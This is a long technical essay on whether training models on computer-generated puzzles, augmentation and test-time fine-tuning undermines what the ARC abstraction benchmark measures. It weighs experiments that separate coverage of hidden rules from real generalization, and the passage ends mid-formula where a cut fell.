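# Does training on generated puzzles defeat the purpose of the ARC benchmark?

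## What ARC was built to measure and why generated training tasks are disputed

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of grid puzzles that tests how well a person or a computer program can work out a new rule from a few examples. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People can solve most of the puzzles without practice, but programs solved far fewer. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles that the organisers had kept hidden, and that the record four years later was only 33%.

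The winning entry of the 2024 competition scored 53.5%. Its makers had trained a language model on many extra computer-generated puzzles, and the 2025 winners also relied heavily on generated puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes models trained on 95,993 generated puzzles. A high score after that much practice could mean that a system has become good at learning new rules, or that the practice puzzles already contained most of the rules in the test.

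### The puzzles and the hidden sets

Each ARC puzzle, called a task, starts with a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must then produce the outputs for one or more test inputs. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use up to ten colours. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, from the foundation that runs the annual competition, gives an example. Three 2×2 input grids each have a single coloured cell, and in each output that colour fills all four cells. The test input has one cell of a new colour, so the correct output is a 2×2 grid filled with that colour.

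A near miss earns nothing. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system submits two complete grids for each test input, and one of them must match the right answer exactly, in size and in every cell. (Chollet's original version allowed three tries.)

The 2019 version of ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, plus 100 semi-private and 100 private ones. Its harder 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, has 1,000 public training tasks and public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* explains that the organisers use the semi-private set for the running leaderboard. They also use it to test commercial models over the internet, so some of its tasks may have leaked to the companies that run those models. They use the private set to decide the prizes, and no outsider sees it.

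Entrants submit a program rather than a list of answers. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, in which the organisers ran each program on four graphics processors without an internet connection and gave it 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden tasks. Entrants did any earlier training on their own machines. They could not copy hidden tasks into their training data, but they could guess what such tasks would look like and generate many tasks of that kind. Outsiders cannot count how many guesses were right because they cannot see the hidden sets.

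### Why Chollet distrusts practice

Much of Chollet's 2019 paper concerns what a test score can show. AI researchers had long measured progress by skill at particular activities, such as chess. This works tolerably well for people, because a strong chess player must have learned the game. But a program's developers can write their own knowledge of the game into it, or give it so much training data that little in the test is new. Chollet argues that in both cases they "buy" the skill, and the score no longer shows how well the system learns.

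His example is a lookup table, a program that stores every situation it has met with the right response and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. The program hardly generalizes at all, yet with unlimited data it could play any video game well, because a dense enough sample leaves every new situation close to a stored one. In its simplest form, the worry about generated tasks is that a program trained on enough of them could solve ARC tasks the same way.

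Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Schematically, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows that bears on the task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures both by the length of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task and H(S) its length. Let H(S | A) be the length of what one would still have to write to obtain S, given the system A as it stands before it sees the task. Then the priors are

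P = (H(S) − H(S | A)) ÷ H(S),

or the share of the solution that the system brings along. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing when one has both A and the shortest program that gets the training examples right. Having that extra program can only reduce what is missing, so generalization difficulty cannot exceed 1 − P, give or take a small constant.

In a hypothetical task whose solution is 200 bits long, a heavily practised system already holds 180 of those bits, so P is 0.9 and generalization difficulty is at most 0.1. A correct answer then scores at most 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. A system that starts with only 40 bits has a P of 0.2 and could score up to 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, but the ARC leaderboard gives both systems one point for a correct answer.

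Nobody can calculate these lengths for a real neural network, and an ARC score measures only the skill. Chollet tried to design the puzzles so that the other quantities would stay steady. Every task has its own rule and only a few demonstration pairs. A solver should need no knowledge beyond what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, small numbers, simple geometry and goal-directed behaviour that they attribute to infants.

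The hidden sets also test what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered before. The definition includes the developer because an engineer who has seen an IQ question can solve it and write the solution into a program. The program can then answer a question it has never encountered, using the engineer's reasoning. A program that generates training tasks may produce a hidden task's rule by accident. The system has then practised a rule its developer never foresaw, so solving the hidden task doesn't meet Chollet's definition either.

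Finally, Chollet claimed that ARC tasks "do not lend themselves well to artificially generating new data". This matters because the same paper advises benchmark designers to avoid tasks for which developers can produce fresh data at will. People wrote most ARC tasks by hand, because if a single program had generated the whole test, entrants might have reverse-engineered that program. Chollet conceded that the 1,000 tasks might overlap in their concepts and so leave room for shortcuts, but he expected competitions to expose any shortcut quickly.

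Taken literally, the claim has not held up. In *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, Hodel (2024) wrote a generator for each of the 400 public training tasks, each able to produce at least 10,000 distinct examples, and other researchers released a collection of 400,000 new tasks. Puzzles in the ARC format proved easy to make, but it may still be hard to make ones that share their rules with the hidden puzzles, and the claim could survive in that narrower sense. The organisers have not given up the ideal behind it, and in *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) still describe ARC as a test for which nobody should be able to prepare.

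The entrants have some justification, though, because a neural network starts without an infant's sense of objects and symmetry and has to acquire it. Chollet suggested that the public training tasks could familiarise an algorithm with Core Knowledge, and more tasks of the same sort might do this better. But a task that teaches a system what an object is may also teach it the answer to a test question.

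### Augmentation and test-time fine-tuning

Two other techniques often come up alongside generated tasks. *Augmentation* makes extra training examples out of an existing task by rotating, reflecting or recolouring its grids, or by reordering its demonstration pairs. Combining eight orientations with a hundred recolourings gives 800 versions of one task. Each rotation, reflection or recolouring must apply to every pair in the task. For example, if objects fall to the bottom edge in every pair, turning only one pair on its side makes it contradict the rest. Hodel warns that fixed augmentation schemes can break examples.

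In *test-time fine-tuning*, the program receives a hidden task and adjusts the model's weights by training further on that task's demonstration pairs before it answers. Three pairs are too few to train on, so entrants first create more by augmentation. The result is a version of the model fitted to that one task.

*From Reasoning to Generalization* (2025) objects that training on augmented examples departs from ARC's aim of solving each task from limited examples, without outside data. This objection seems too broad. Rotating a demonstration pair adds nothing from outside the task except the developer's guess that ARC rules usually still hold after rotation, whereas a large corpus of generated tasks adds rules from outside the task.

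### Three distances from the training data

A correct answer shows more when the task is less like anything the system has practised. In one invented task, the rule is "recolour the largest object, then reflect it". Each input contains several shapes. In the output, the largest is now red and flipped from left to right, and the others are unchanged.

The task might be a *new instance of a known rule*. In that case, the training data included the same rule on other grids, with other shapes, and the system only has to recognise it and apply it. Hodel's generators supply this kind of data, but Hodel calls generalization across different tasks "much more relevant". When choosing tasks, the ARC-AGI-2 team considered two redundant if one program would probably solve both.

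A test task might also require a *new combination of known operations*. For example, some training tasks recoloured the largest object and others reflected an object, but none did both. A task even further from the training tasks might require a *new operation*. If no training task reflected anything, the system must infer reflection from the demonstration pairs. *OMEGA* (2025) makes a similar distinction in mathematics between harder versions of familiar problems, combinations of learned strategies, and problems that demand a different way of thinking.

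It is difficult to guarantee that an operation is new to a language model. The data used before any ARC training usually includes descriptions of mirror images and code that flips arrays, so reflection is hardly new to the model even if the ARC training corpus omits it.

Two readings of the competition scores lead to different predictions at these distances. On the coverage reading, the systems succeed because their training data already contained the rules of the hidden tasks, or close variants. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that this is true of leading commercial models. On the generalization reading, training has made the systems better at working out rules they have not seen.

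| The test task is | Coverage reading predicts | Generalization reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| a new instance of a known rule | high success | high success |
| a new combination of known operations | a steep drop, unless the corpus happens to contain the combination | a moderate drop |
| a new operation | almost no success | some success, with help from test-time fine-tuning |

Success on new instances of known rules cannot distinguish between the readings. Most of the argument is about new combinations of rules, and a big corpus quite possibly contains many of those used in ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps and that the same types of transformation recur. A set of 100 operations gives 10,000 ordered pairs, which existing corpora are easily large enough to cover, but 100 million chains of four. These counts are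 crude because real operations have settings, such as colour or direction, but they suggest that the multi-step tasks of ARC-AGI-2 should be much harder to cover.

ARC's designers evidently count recombining known operations as generalization. The solver that Chollet sketched in 2019 reuses and recombines pieces of earlier solutions, and the ARC-AGI-2 team set out to test the combining of known rules in novel ways. The 2024 competition report describes test-time fine-tuning as a shallow recombination of the many building blocks inside a language model. But the designers do not credit every kind of recombination. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, nearly all by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations, and the organisers took this as a flaw in the tasks. It seems fair to count recombination as generalization when the training data lacked the combination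 and the system found it from the demonstration pairs without an exhaustive search.

Generated puzzles can teach that ability, at least on a small scale. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built puzzles from five kinds of transformation and trained a small model, with 5.7 million parameters, on about 83,000 sets of them. They held out certain combinations for the test. For example, the model might train on translation with rotation and reflection, then be tested on translation with rotation and extension. It did about as well on these puzzles as the 2024 ARC Prize winner, a model over a thousand times larger. However, the setting was far narrower than ARC, and each test puzzle included examples of the transformations singly and in pairs before the model had to combine all three.

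### Why one total score cannot decide

Let c be the share of hidden tasks that the training data cover, a the success rate on those tasks, and b the success rate on the rest. The total score is then

c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Suppose the training data cover 60% of the hidden tasks, and a system solves 85% of those but only 6.25% of the others. Covered tasks contribute 51 points and uncovered tasks 2.5, for a total of 53.5%, the winning score of 2024. A second system that solves 53.5% of both covered and uncovered tasks would get the same total, even though its performance doesn't depend on coverage. The leaderboard reports only the total, not the share of tasks covered or the accuracy on covered and uncovered tasks.

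A rise in the score after adding generated tasks is just as ambiguous. With 40% coverage and the same success rates, 85% on covered tasks and 6.25% on uncovered ones, the score is 37.75%. A larger corpus might raise coverage to 60%, which would bring the score to 53.5% without any improvement on uncovered tasks. The score would also reach 53.5% if coverage stayed at 40% and success on uncovered tasks rose to 32.5%.

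Even separate scores for covered and uncovered tasks could mislead, because generators probably produce simple rules more often than complicated ones, and any solver tends to do better on simple rules. To separate the effect of coverage from that of difficulty, an experimenter has to keep the test tasks fixed and vary the training data.

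## Experiments that change the training tasks

### More examples of the same 400 rules

RE-ARC, Hodel's set of generators for the 400 public training tasks, adds examples but no new rules, so its effect is easier to interpret than that of other corpora. Each generator is a Python function, typically about 40 lines long, that builds new pairs of grids for one task. Hodel varied any feature that the original pairs share but the rule does not require. *ARC-GEN* (2025), which presents a later set of generators, gives the example of a task about boxes, for which RE-ARC varies the number of boxes, their colours and the grid size. A second program for each task, the verifier, computes the output from the input alone, so users can discard any pair for which its output differs from the generator's.

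To study how many examples a model needs to learn a single task, Hodel suggested training a separate model on each task with a fixed number of examples, then testing it on further examples of the same task. A difficulty setting lets researchers train on small grids with few objects and test on large, crowded ones. Hodel doubted that such experiments could show directly which methods would solve ARC. Entrants soon used the generators instead to train models for a test made up of other tasks. The MindsAI team added RE-ARC data in early 2024, and *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that the team's results improved.

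The most informative measurements come from networks that, unlike language models, train only on ARC data. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) describes a network that treats each task as turning one picture into another. With only the original pairs of the 400 training tasks, it solved 31.5% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Ten RE-ARC pairs per task raised this to 38.6%, 100 pairs to 52.3% and 1,000 pairs to 54.0%. A second series of runs varied the number of training tasks. Accuracy was 26.4% with none, when the network could learn only from the test task itself, and rose to 43.1% with 16 tasks, 49.6% with 80 and 54.5% with all 400.

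The second series evidently included RE-ARC pairs, because 400 tasks without them gave only 31.5%. Many examples of 16 rules therefore helped more than a few examples of 400 rules. Going from no rules to 16 gained about 67 of the 400 evaluation tasks. It seems unlikely that so many of these were close variants of the 16, so the network more probably learned how objects, borders and colours tend to behave in ARC, which is roughly the Core Knowledge that Chollet wanted every solver to have. Adding the other 384 rules gained only about 46 more tasks, and that improvement could come either from this general knowledge or from evaluation tasks that resemble the added rules.

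*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested another small network trained from scratch. Training on RE-ARC raised its accuracy on the same evaluation set from 60.0% to 78.5%. With or without RE-ARC, the network trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, but never on their test outputs, so training on those pairs cannot explain the difference.

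The result somewhat favors generalization, but coverage could still explain it. A few pairs may be too few to learn a rule properly, so RE-ARC may have helped the network master rules that it had half learned and that many evaluation tasks repeat. If success on these covered tasks had risen from 60% to 100% and nothing else had improved, they would have to make up 46% of the evaluation set to account for the gain. This is possible, since ARC-AGI-1 tasks often reuse simple transformations, but it is a lot for a test in which every task was supposed to have its own rule. Some of the gain came from better choices among candidate answers. Even without RE-ARC, the right grid was among the network's top 1,000 candidates for 80% of the tasks, compared with 91% with RE-ARC.

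For ARC-AGI-2, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent write generators for all 1,000 public training tasks and called the collection Re-ARC2. Accuracy on the public evaluation tasks was 18.6% without generated pairs, 28.5% with RE-ARC and 37.2% with Re-ARC2. Re-ARC2 includes more rules than RE-ARC, and they come from the same version of the benchmark as the test, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more rules from the effect of their resemblance to the test. Rotating and recolouring the generated pairs ten times as often raised the score only from 36.0% to 37.2%.

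### Rules remixed by a language model

BARC, unlike RE-ARC, adds new rules. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 "seed" programs by hand for public training tasks. Each seed contains an English description of the rule, a function that turns an input grid into the correct output, and a function that generates random inputs. They gave a language model several of the descriptions, and it generated a new one that altered or combined them. For example, combining a seed about extending lines to a wall with one about counting objects might produce a task in which the number of objects sets the length of the line. The model then generated code for the new description, with the most similar seeds as examples, and running that code produced the grids.

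The researchers next tested their models on the training tasks, picked 60 that the models still struggled with and wrote seeds for those as well. They generated 200,000 tasks from the resulting 160 seeds. The better-known collection of 400,000 combines these with the tasks from their earlier experiments and 100,000 examples from RE-ARC.

Li and colleagues trained two models on these tasks, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. One writes up to 20,000 candidate programs for each test task, and the system keeps those that reproduce every demonstration pair. The other predicts the output grid directly, and the system uses its prediction only if no program fits the demonstrations. With test-time fine-tuning of the grid-predicting model, the combined system solved 56.75% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, close to the average person's 60.2%.

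With test-time fine-tuning, the grid-predicting model solved 29.75% of the tasks after training on 200,000 generated puzzles and 39.25% after training on 400,000. Either interpretation predicts such a gain from a larger training set.

Writing more seeds soon stopped helping. Li and colleagues conjecture that each seed introduces a few core concepts and that a modest number of seeds can demonstrate nearly all the important ones. If they are right, the larger corpora mostly added new combinations of known operations. The scores cannot show whether the models saw the combinations in the test during training or learned to combine operations themselves.

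Another experiment changed the quality of the corpus by using GPT-4 instead of the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions. It still used 100 seeds and 100,000 tasks. The program-writing model improved from 11.1% to 18.8%, the grid-predicting model only from 13.5% to 15.3%, and the two together from 19.5% to 26.5%. Li and colleagues found the GPT-4 tasks richer and more diverse, so these tasks may have covered more of the test. But both models trained on the same tasks, so if better coverage were the whole explanation, the grid-predicting model should have improved about as much. Perhaps the richer tasks mainly helped the program-writing model write better programs.

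Li and colleagues ask whether training on 400,000 generated problems is cheating. They answer that the true training data are the 160 seeds, and they compare the remixes to dreams, in which a learner rehearses what it has already experienced. On this view, their method uses a lot of computation but very little data. The GPT-4 experiment is a problem for this defence, because both corpora grew from 100 seeds, yet switching the language model changed the combined score by seven points. The language model evidently contributed its own knowledge, which would count as priors or experience in Chollet's formula, just as the seeds do.

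A comparison with people gives the coverage reading some support. Li and colleagues sorted the evaluation tasks by how many people solved them. The models did better than people on the hardest fifth and worse on the easiest fifth. The researchers suggest that some rules are simple to write in Python but hard for people to see, while the generator does not produce some kinds of task that people solve easily. If so, the models did best where the generator was most likely to have given them practice. But some rules may also be easier for a neural network regardless of its training.

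A reduced version of the system, small enough to run on the competition's computers, solved 36.5% of the public evaluation tasks but only 19% of the private ones. The private tasks may be harder, or the corpus may cover them less well.

### The NVARC puzzles

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA generated puzzles for NVARC, their winning entry of 2025. They built on the 2024 entry of a team called the ARChitects, which had benefited from BARC's data. NVIDIA explains that elaborate reasoning by a large language model would not have fitted into the competition's time limit, so the team did this work beforehand. They broke puzzles down into concepts and had language models write new puzzles in several stages, along with the code to produce the grids. The entry used a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, trained on these puzzles.

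The NVARC code repository lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, the exact training set had 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, or about 31 versions of each puzzle. About 90% of it was synthetic, and the other sources included RE-ARC and two small collections of ARC-like tasks.

NVIDIA writes that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". Recognizing patterns would be expected under the coverage reading, but adapting them could involve some generalization. The quote is a company's summary of a design, and NVIDIA gives no score for the same system without the generated puzzles.

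### Real tasks against generated ones

In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (November 2026), Nguyen Minh Thang and Trinh Thi Phuong continued training the NVARC model on real ARC tasks, generated tasks or mixtures of the two, and then measured its score on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2.

Nguyen and Trinh's main corpus contains 12,000 rules. A program assembled each rule from a fixed vocabulary of operations, without using a language model. One rule, for example, overlays the three highest objects in the grid, aligned at their top right corners, and keeps only the cells they share. Nguyen and Trinh admitted a rule only if it behaved differently from every other rule on a fixed set of test grids or typed inputs. They also rejected a task if a closely related rule explained its pairs too well, or if any of 12 shortcut programs could solve it. With several tasks per rule, the corpus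 contains 95,993 tasks.

The real tasks came from the public sets of both versions of ARC. There were 1,920 records but only 1,147 different tasks, because most ARC-AGI-1 tasks reappear in ARC-AGI-2.

| Further training of the NVARC model | Runs | Mean semi-private score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 28.96 |
| 1,920 real records | 22 | 31.72 |
| 1,920 real records, then a mixture with 25% generated tasks | 1 | 29.31 |
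| 1,920 real records and all 95,993 tasks of the main corpus | 1 | 28.61 |
| A mixture with 86% generated and 12% real tasks | 1 | 28.47 |
| 1,920 real records and 5,580 generated tasks | 1 | 28.06 |
| Mainly 36,000 tasks from 72 programs | 2 | 26.88 |

Repeated runs of the same system differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The 2.76-point gain from training on real tasks is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. Most of the models trained on generated tasks had only one run each, and none is clearly better or worse than the original NVARC model. But all five scored below the average of the model trained only on real tasks, and running such models alongside it on other processors did not raise the average either.

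A little over a thousand real tasks helped, while nearly a hundred thousand generated ones had no detectable benefit. If practice on any varied set of rules improved the ability to work out new ones, the generated tasks should have helped at least somewhat. The benefit seems to have depended on how closely the tasks resembled ARC, which favours the coverage explanation.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the runs also differed in length and other settings. In the run with the whole corpus, real tasks were only about 2% of the examples, and the model saw each of them in two versions instead of 16. It may have failed to match the real-task model because the real tasks were too diluted, not because the generated ones did any harm.

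The run with 36,000 tasks from 72 programs gives more direct evidence. Training raised the model's accuracy on new tasks from the same programs from 14 to 148 out of 240. On 47 test inputs from real ARC tasks, its correct answers went from 9 to 8. As the coverage reading predicts, the model improved on new instances of rules it had practised but not on the real ARC tasks.

A smaller test, however, suggests that the model's success does not depend on coverage. Nguyen and Trinh gave the original NVARC model 30 tasks that they had generated and it had never trained on. With test-time fine-tuning, it solved 6 of them (20%), compared with 3 of 18 inputs from real ARC-AGI-2 tasks (17%). If its success depended on coverage, it should have done much worse on rules from an unfamiliar generator. The samples are too small to be strong evidence, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

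The results also depend on how much training a model has already had. The NVARC model had already trained on 3.26 million samples, nearly all of them generated, and may have had little left to learn from more of them. The network in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* started untrained and gained a great deal from just 16 rules. Generated tasks may first teach a model the basics needed for any ARC task, and after that help mainly with the rules they contain. Nguyen and Trinh's results therefore cannot show how much the first 3.26 million samples contributed to general ability.

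Their tasks also look unlike ARC tasks. The median input grid has 750 cells, against 361 in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. The output has the same shape as the input in 10.2% of the generated pairs, against 69.8% of the ARC pairs, and the generated outputs are never larger than their inputs. Colours change their roles from one pair to the next, and a strip of ten cells at the edge of each input serves as the key. Real tasks may have helped because they familiarised the model with ARC's usual grid sizes and colours, even if they contained none of the hidden rules. Redrawing the same 12,000 rules on ARC-like grids and repeating the training would test this. If the new version raised the semi-private score, the original corpus probably failed because of its format, and the case for coverage would be weaker.

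## Experiments that change test-time training or the novelty of the puzzles

Test-time fine-tuning trains a model on the hidden task, so it can raise a score without any change to the corpus. Researchers can roughly measure how much the model gained from that task by running the same model again without the fine-tuning.

### How one puzzle becomes a training set

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method. Suppose a task has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C. The program hides C's output and makes a new problem of producing it from C's input and pairs A and B. The task already includes C's output, so the program can check the result. Hiding the output of A or B instead gives two more problems, and swapping the order of the two complete pairs doubles the total to six. The program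 then rotates, reflects, recolours and enlarges these problems to make up to 250.

Next the program trains an adapter on them, a much smaller set of extra weights for this one task, and leaves the model's billions of original weights unchanged. The adapted model then answers the real test input several times, each time with the whole task turned or reflected differently, or with its pairs in another order. The program returns every answer to the original orientation and selects the guesses in two rounds of voting. The three most common answers under each transformation go into the second round, and the two most common there become the two permitted guesses.

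Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of their test-time training method one at a time to see which ones matter. They used a model with 1 billion parameters and 80 public evaluation tasks from ARC-AGI-1.

| Version | Tasks solved (of 80) |
|---|---|
| No test-time fine-tuning | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| One adapter shared by all the tasks | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, without the other pairs as context | 18 |
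| No rotated, reflected or recoloured versions | 13 |

(The paper prints 5 and 29 as percentages, but it equates a drop of 16 tasks with 55%, which works only if 29 is a number of tasks.)

The full method needs the transformed copies for more than half of the tasks it solves. The shared adapter's result is harder to interpret because the adapter trained on the pairs of every task. The 22 tasks it solved could reflect general familiarity with the ARC format or a grasp of particular rules. Fine-tuning on 79 of the tasks and testing on the 80th would separate these two explanations.

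Before test-time fine-tuning, the model had trained on RE-ARC and on tasks from 6,426 new generators that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written. Akyürek and colleagues varied this earlier training too. The resulting models did about equally well before test-time fine-tuning but diverged after it. To the researchers' surprise, the model trained without the GPT-written tasks then beat the one trained on everything. If coverage drove the scores, removing thousands of rules should have lowered them. But the tasks may have been poor, since the researchers could find no simple rule for three of the six examples they show.

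A different corpus did seem to help. On all 400 public evaluation tasks, test-time fine-tuning and voting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. Replacing that model with BARC's grid-predicting model, while keeping the same test-time procedure, gave 53.0%, or about 24 more tasks, although swapping models changes more than the corpus. But in *Solution Summary*, Guillermo Barbadillo, a 2024 entrant who publishes as ironbar, reports that adding BARC's 400,000 tasks to the training data of a much smaller model brought no significant improvement on public or hidden tasks. Barbadillo guesses that the tasks contained little that the original ARC tasks did not. By contrast, test-time fine-tuning increased the number of hidden tasks one of Barbadillo's models solved from 11 to 33.

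Test-time training also works without a corpus of generated puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks, with ten solved examples of each task and no preliminary training on generated tasks. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. The gain is much smaller than on ARC, but the model started from a much higher accuracy and had no rotated or reflected copies of the examples to train on.

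### Voting, searching and the claim of new abstractions

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of the MindsAI team, who brought test-time fine-tuning to ARC, measured its effect on the 100 private tasks. Their paper *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* compares three versions of the language model LongT5, each given two hours on a single graphics processor.

| Model and ARC training | Direct answer | With voting | With fine-tuning and voting |
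|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized, full training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about a tenth of the data | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Small, about a tenth of the data | 0 | 5 | 12 |

For the medium-sized model, voting over transformed views multiplied the score by 2.6, and fine-tuning multiplied it by another 3. Cole and Osman attribute the second gain to learning. They consider the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, to be half of a deep-learning system, and argue that entrants who freeze the weights before the test do without it. In their view, an optimizer that keeps running during the test can form abstractions that the network did not have before.

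They illustrate this with a puzzle whose answer is the colour of the only line that crosses no other. A solver might at first choose the thinnest line, because that fits the first few examples. Once it has read the grids this way, it will keep missing the evidence against that idea. Training on the demonstration pairs penalises the mistaken reading and lets the model process the grids afresh.

Cole and Osman also suggest that part of the gain comes from applying rules more accurately. A model may have the right rule and still get a cell or two wrong, which scores nothing, and fine-tuning can correct those errors. Solving a task this way shows no new abstraction. It is not possible to tell from the private-set scores how many of the 26 additional tasks were of this kind.

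The table also counts against the view that test-time learning makes the corpus unnecessary. The large model, with a tenth of the data, scored higher than the smaller one before fine-tuning but much lower after it. So the extra ARC training seems to have helped mainly by making fine-tuning more effective, although the difference in model size makes the comparison less certain. Cole and Osman reply that the training data teach habits any ARC solver needs, such as preferring simple rules and testing a guess against every pair, and do not merely "leak" solutions. To discourage memorising, they also made their generators give more examples than a rule strictly needs, because they had noticed that a model shown ambiguous puzzles tends to store the missing details in its weights. But the scores would follow the same pattern if training on the corpus had stored the right rules in the weights and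 fine-tuning then brought them out.

The ARChitects, who won the 2024 prize, improved the other half of the procedure, which is choosing an answer. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025), a language model writes a grid cell by cell and assigns a probability to each choice. The program follows every branch but abandons a partial grid once its total probability falls below a threshold, usually 9%. It then shows the model each finished candidate under 16 transformed views and multiplies the probabilities the model gives it.

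Multiplying the probabilities sharply lowers the score of a candidate that seems unlikely under even one view. Suppose one grid gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 under three views, and another gets 0.3 under all three. The first has the higher average, but its product is 0.0025 and the second's is 0.027, so the program selects the second.

On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the model solved 18.3% before test-time fine-tuning and 44.5% after it. Answering under 16 views raised the score to 62.5%, ranking answers by the product raised it to 67.6%, and the search raised it to 71.6%. These last three steps added 27 points without changing the model's weights, so the fine-tuned model could already produce those answers, and the gain came from selecting them better.

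For these experiments, Franzen and colleagues trained only on RE-ARC. They left out corpora with new rules because these might contain the concepts of the evaluation tasks and make those tasks easier than intended. A model can therefore solve more than 70% of the public evaluation tasks without training on generated puzzles whose rules go beyond those of the 400 training tasks. This is strong evidence against the view that large corpora of new rules account for the high scores on ARC-AGI-1. The training tasks themselves, or the language model's earlier training data, could still have covered the concepts of the evaluation tasks. That earlier data may have included the public puzzles.

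### Tasks built to be new

Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, raises this last objection against Akyürek and colleagues, who acknowledge that their model may have seen the public tasks. To address it, Ouellette built a small version of ARC and controlled all the ARC-style data. Its 14 training rules use flips, shifts by one cell and recolouring to green. One of them shifts everything down a row and then flips the grid from left to right. Seven test rules combine the same operations in ways that the training rules do not. For example, one turns every coloured cell green and moves it diagonally up and to the right.

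Ouellette trained Barbadillo's test-time fine-tuning system on 800,000 pairs from the 14 rules. To keep out outside knowledge, Ouellette started its language model from random weights and removed the augmentations that would have reproduced test rules. Ouellette compared it with GridCoder 2, which writes a program one instruction at a time. GridCoder 2 runs each instruction and uses the resulting grid to choose the next one, always extending the most probable program so far, until a program reproduces the required outputs. Both systems had three minutes per puzzle.

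GridCoder 2 solved 80% of the test puzzles, while test-time fine-tuning solved 10%. Without its search, GridCoder 2 also solved only 10%, so neither neural network generalized much by itself. The gain came from the search, which could try a combination, check the result and try another.

This seems hard to square with the success of test-time fine-tuning in the competitions, so Ouellette put the missing parts back.

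| Language pretraining | Augmentation | Test-time fine-tuning | Test puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | Yes | 90 |
| Yes | All | No | 50 |
| No | All | Yes | 35.7 |
| No | Without those that reproduce test rules | Yes | 10 |

Part of the recovery occurs because augmentation can add new rules to the training data, as well as new examples. None of the 14 training rules shifts cells to the left, but reflecting both grids of a "shift right" puzzle turns it into a "shift left" puzzle. When the training data included such augmentations, success on the "shift left" rule rose from 0% to 90%.

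The larger part depends on language pretraining. Ouellette concludes that test-time fine-tuning mainly draws out knowledge that the model already has but fails to use when it answers directly, and reports no substantial evidence that the model can learn a new task at test time.

Cole and Osman would say that the same improvement comes from making new abstractions. Ouellette's figures suggest that the two accounts differ less than they seem to. On the rule that recolours and moves diagonally, the pretrained model solved nothing without fine-tuning and 90% with it. Without pretraining, fine-tuning reached only 10%. No training rule combines recolouring with a shift, and reflecting or rotating a training puzzle would not create the combination. The model had very probably seen both operations before, but it is much less likely to have seen them combined on grids. If so, it found a new combination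 of known operations from three demonstration pairs, which ARC's designers accept as generalization. Neither study shows a model learning an operation that was new to it.

This rests on one rule and ten puzzles, and nobody can search everything that the language model read. Ouellette also does not report the most useful version of the experiment, which would keep pretraining and fine-tuning but remove the leaking augmentations. The 10% result is a harsh test of Cole and Osman's theory. They argue that fine-tuning succeeds only after broad training has taught the network basic habits, and a network that has seen 14 rules has had little chance to learn them.

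GridCoder 2 is also limited to the operations that its developer wrote into its programming language. When Ouellette moved to the real training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, an expanded language of 45 basic elements could express solutions to at most 18 of them, mainly because it had no way to detect objects. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of the 18, or 1.5% of the whole set.

### Systems without a generated corpus

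Training without a corpus tests more directly how much of ARC needs one. CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), goes furthest. For each puzzle, it starts a new network with random weights and trains it on nothing but that puzzle's demonstration pairs and test input. The network has only 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.

The idea is to look for the shortest description of the puzzle. A program that prints the puzzle, with the missing answer filled in somehow, could store every cell separately, but it would be long. A program that exploits the rule would be shorter, and its answer is more likely to be right. Searching through all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu have a network turn random numbers into grids and adjust it to minimise

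KL(learned input ‖ random noise) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids).

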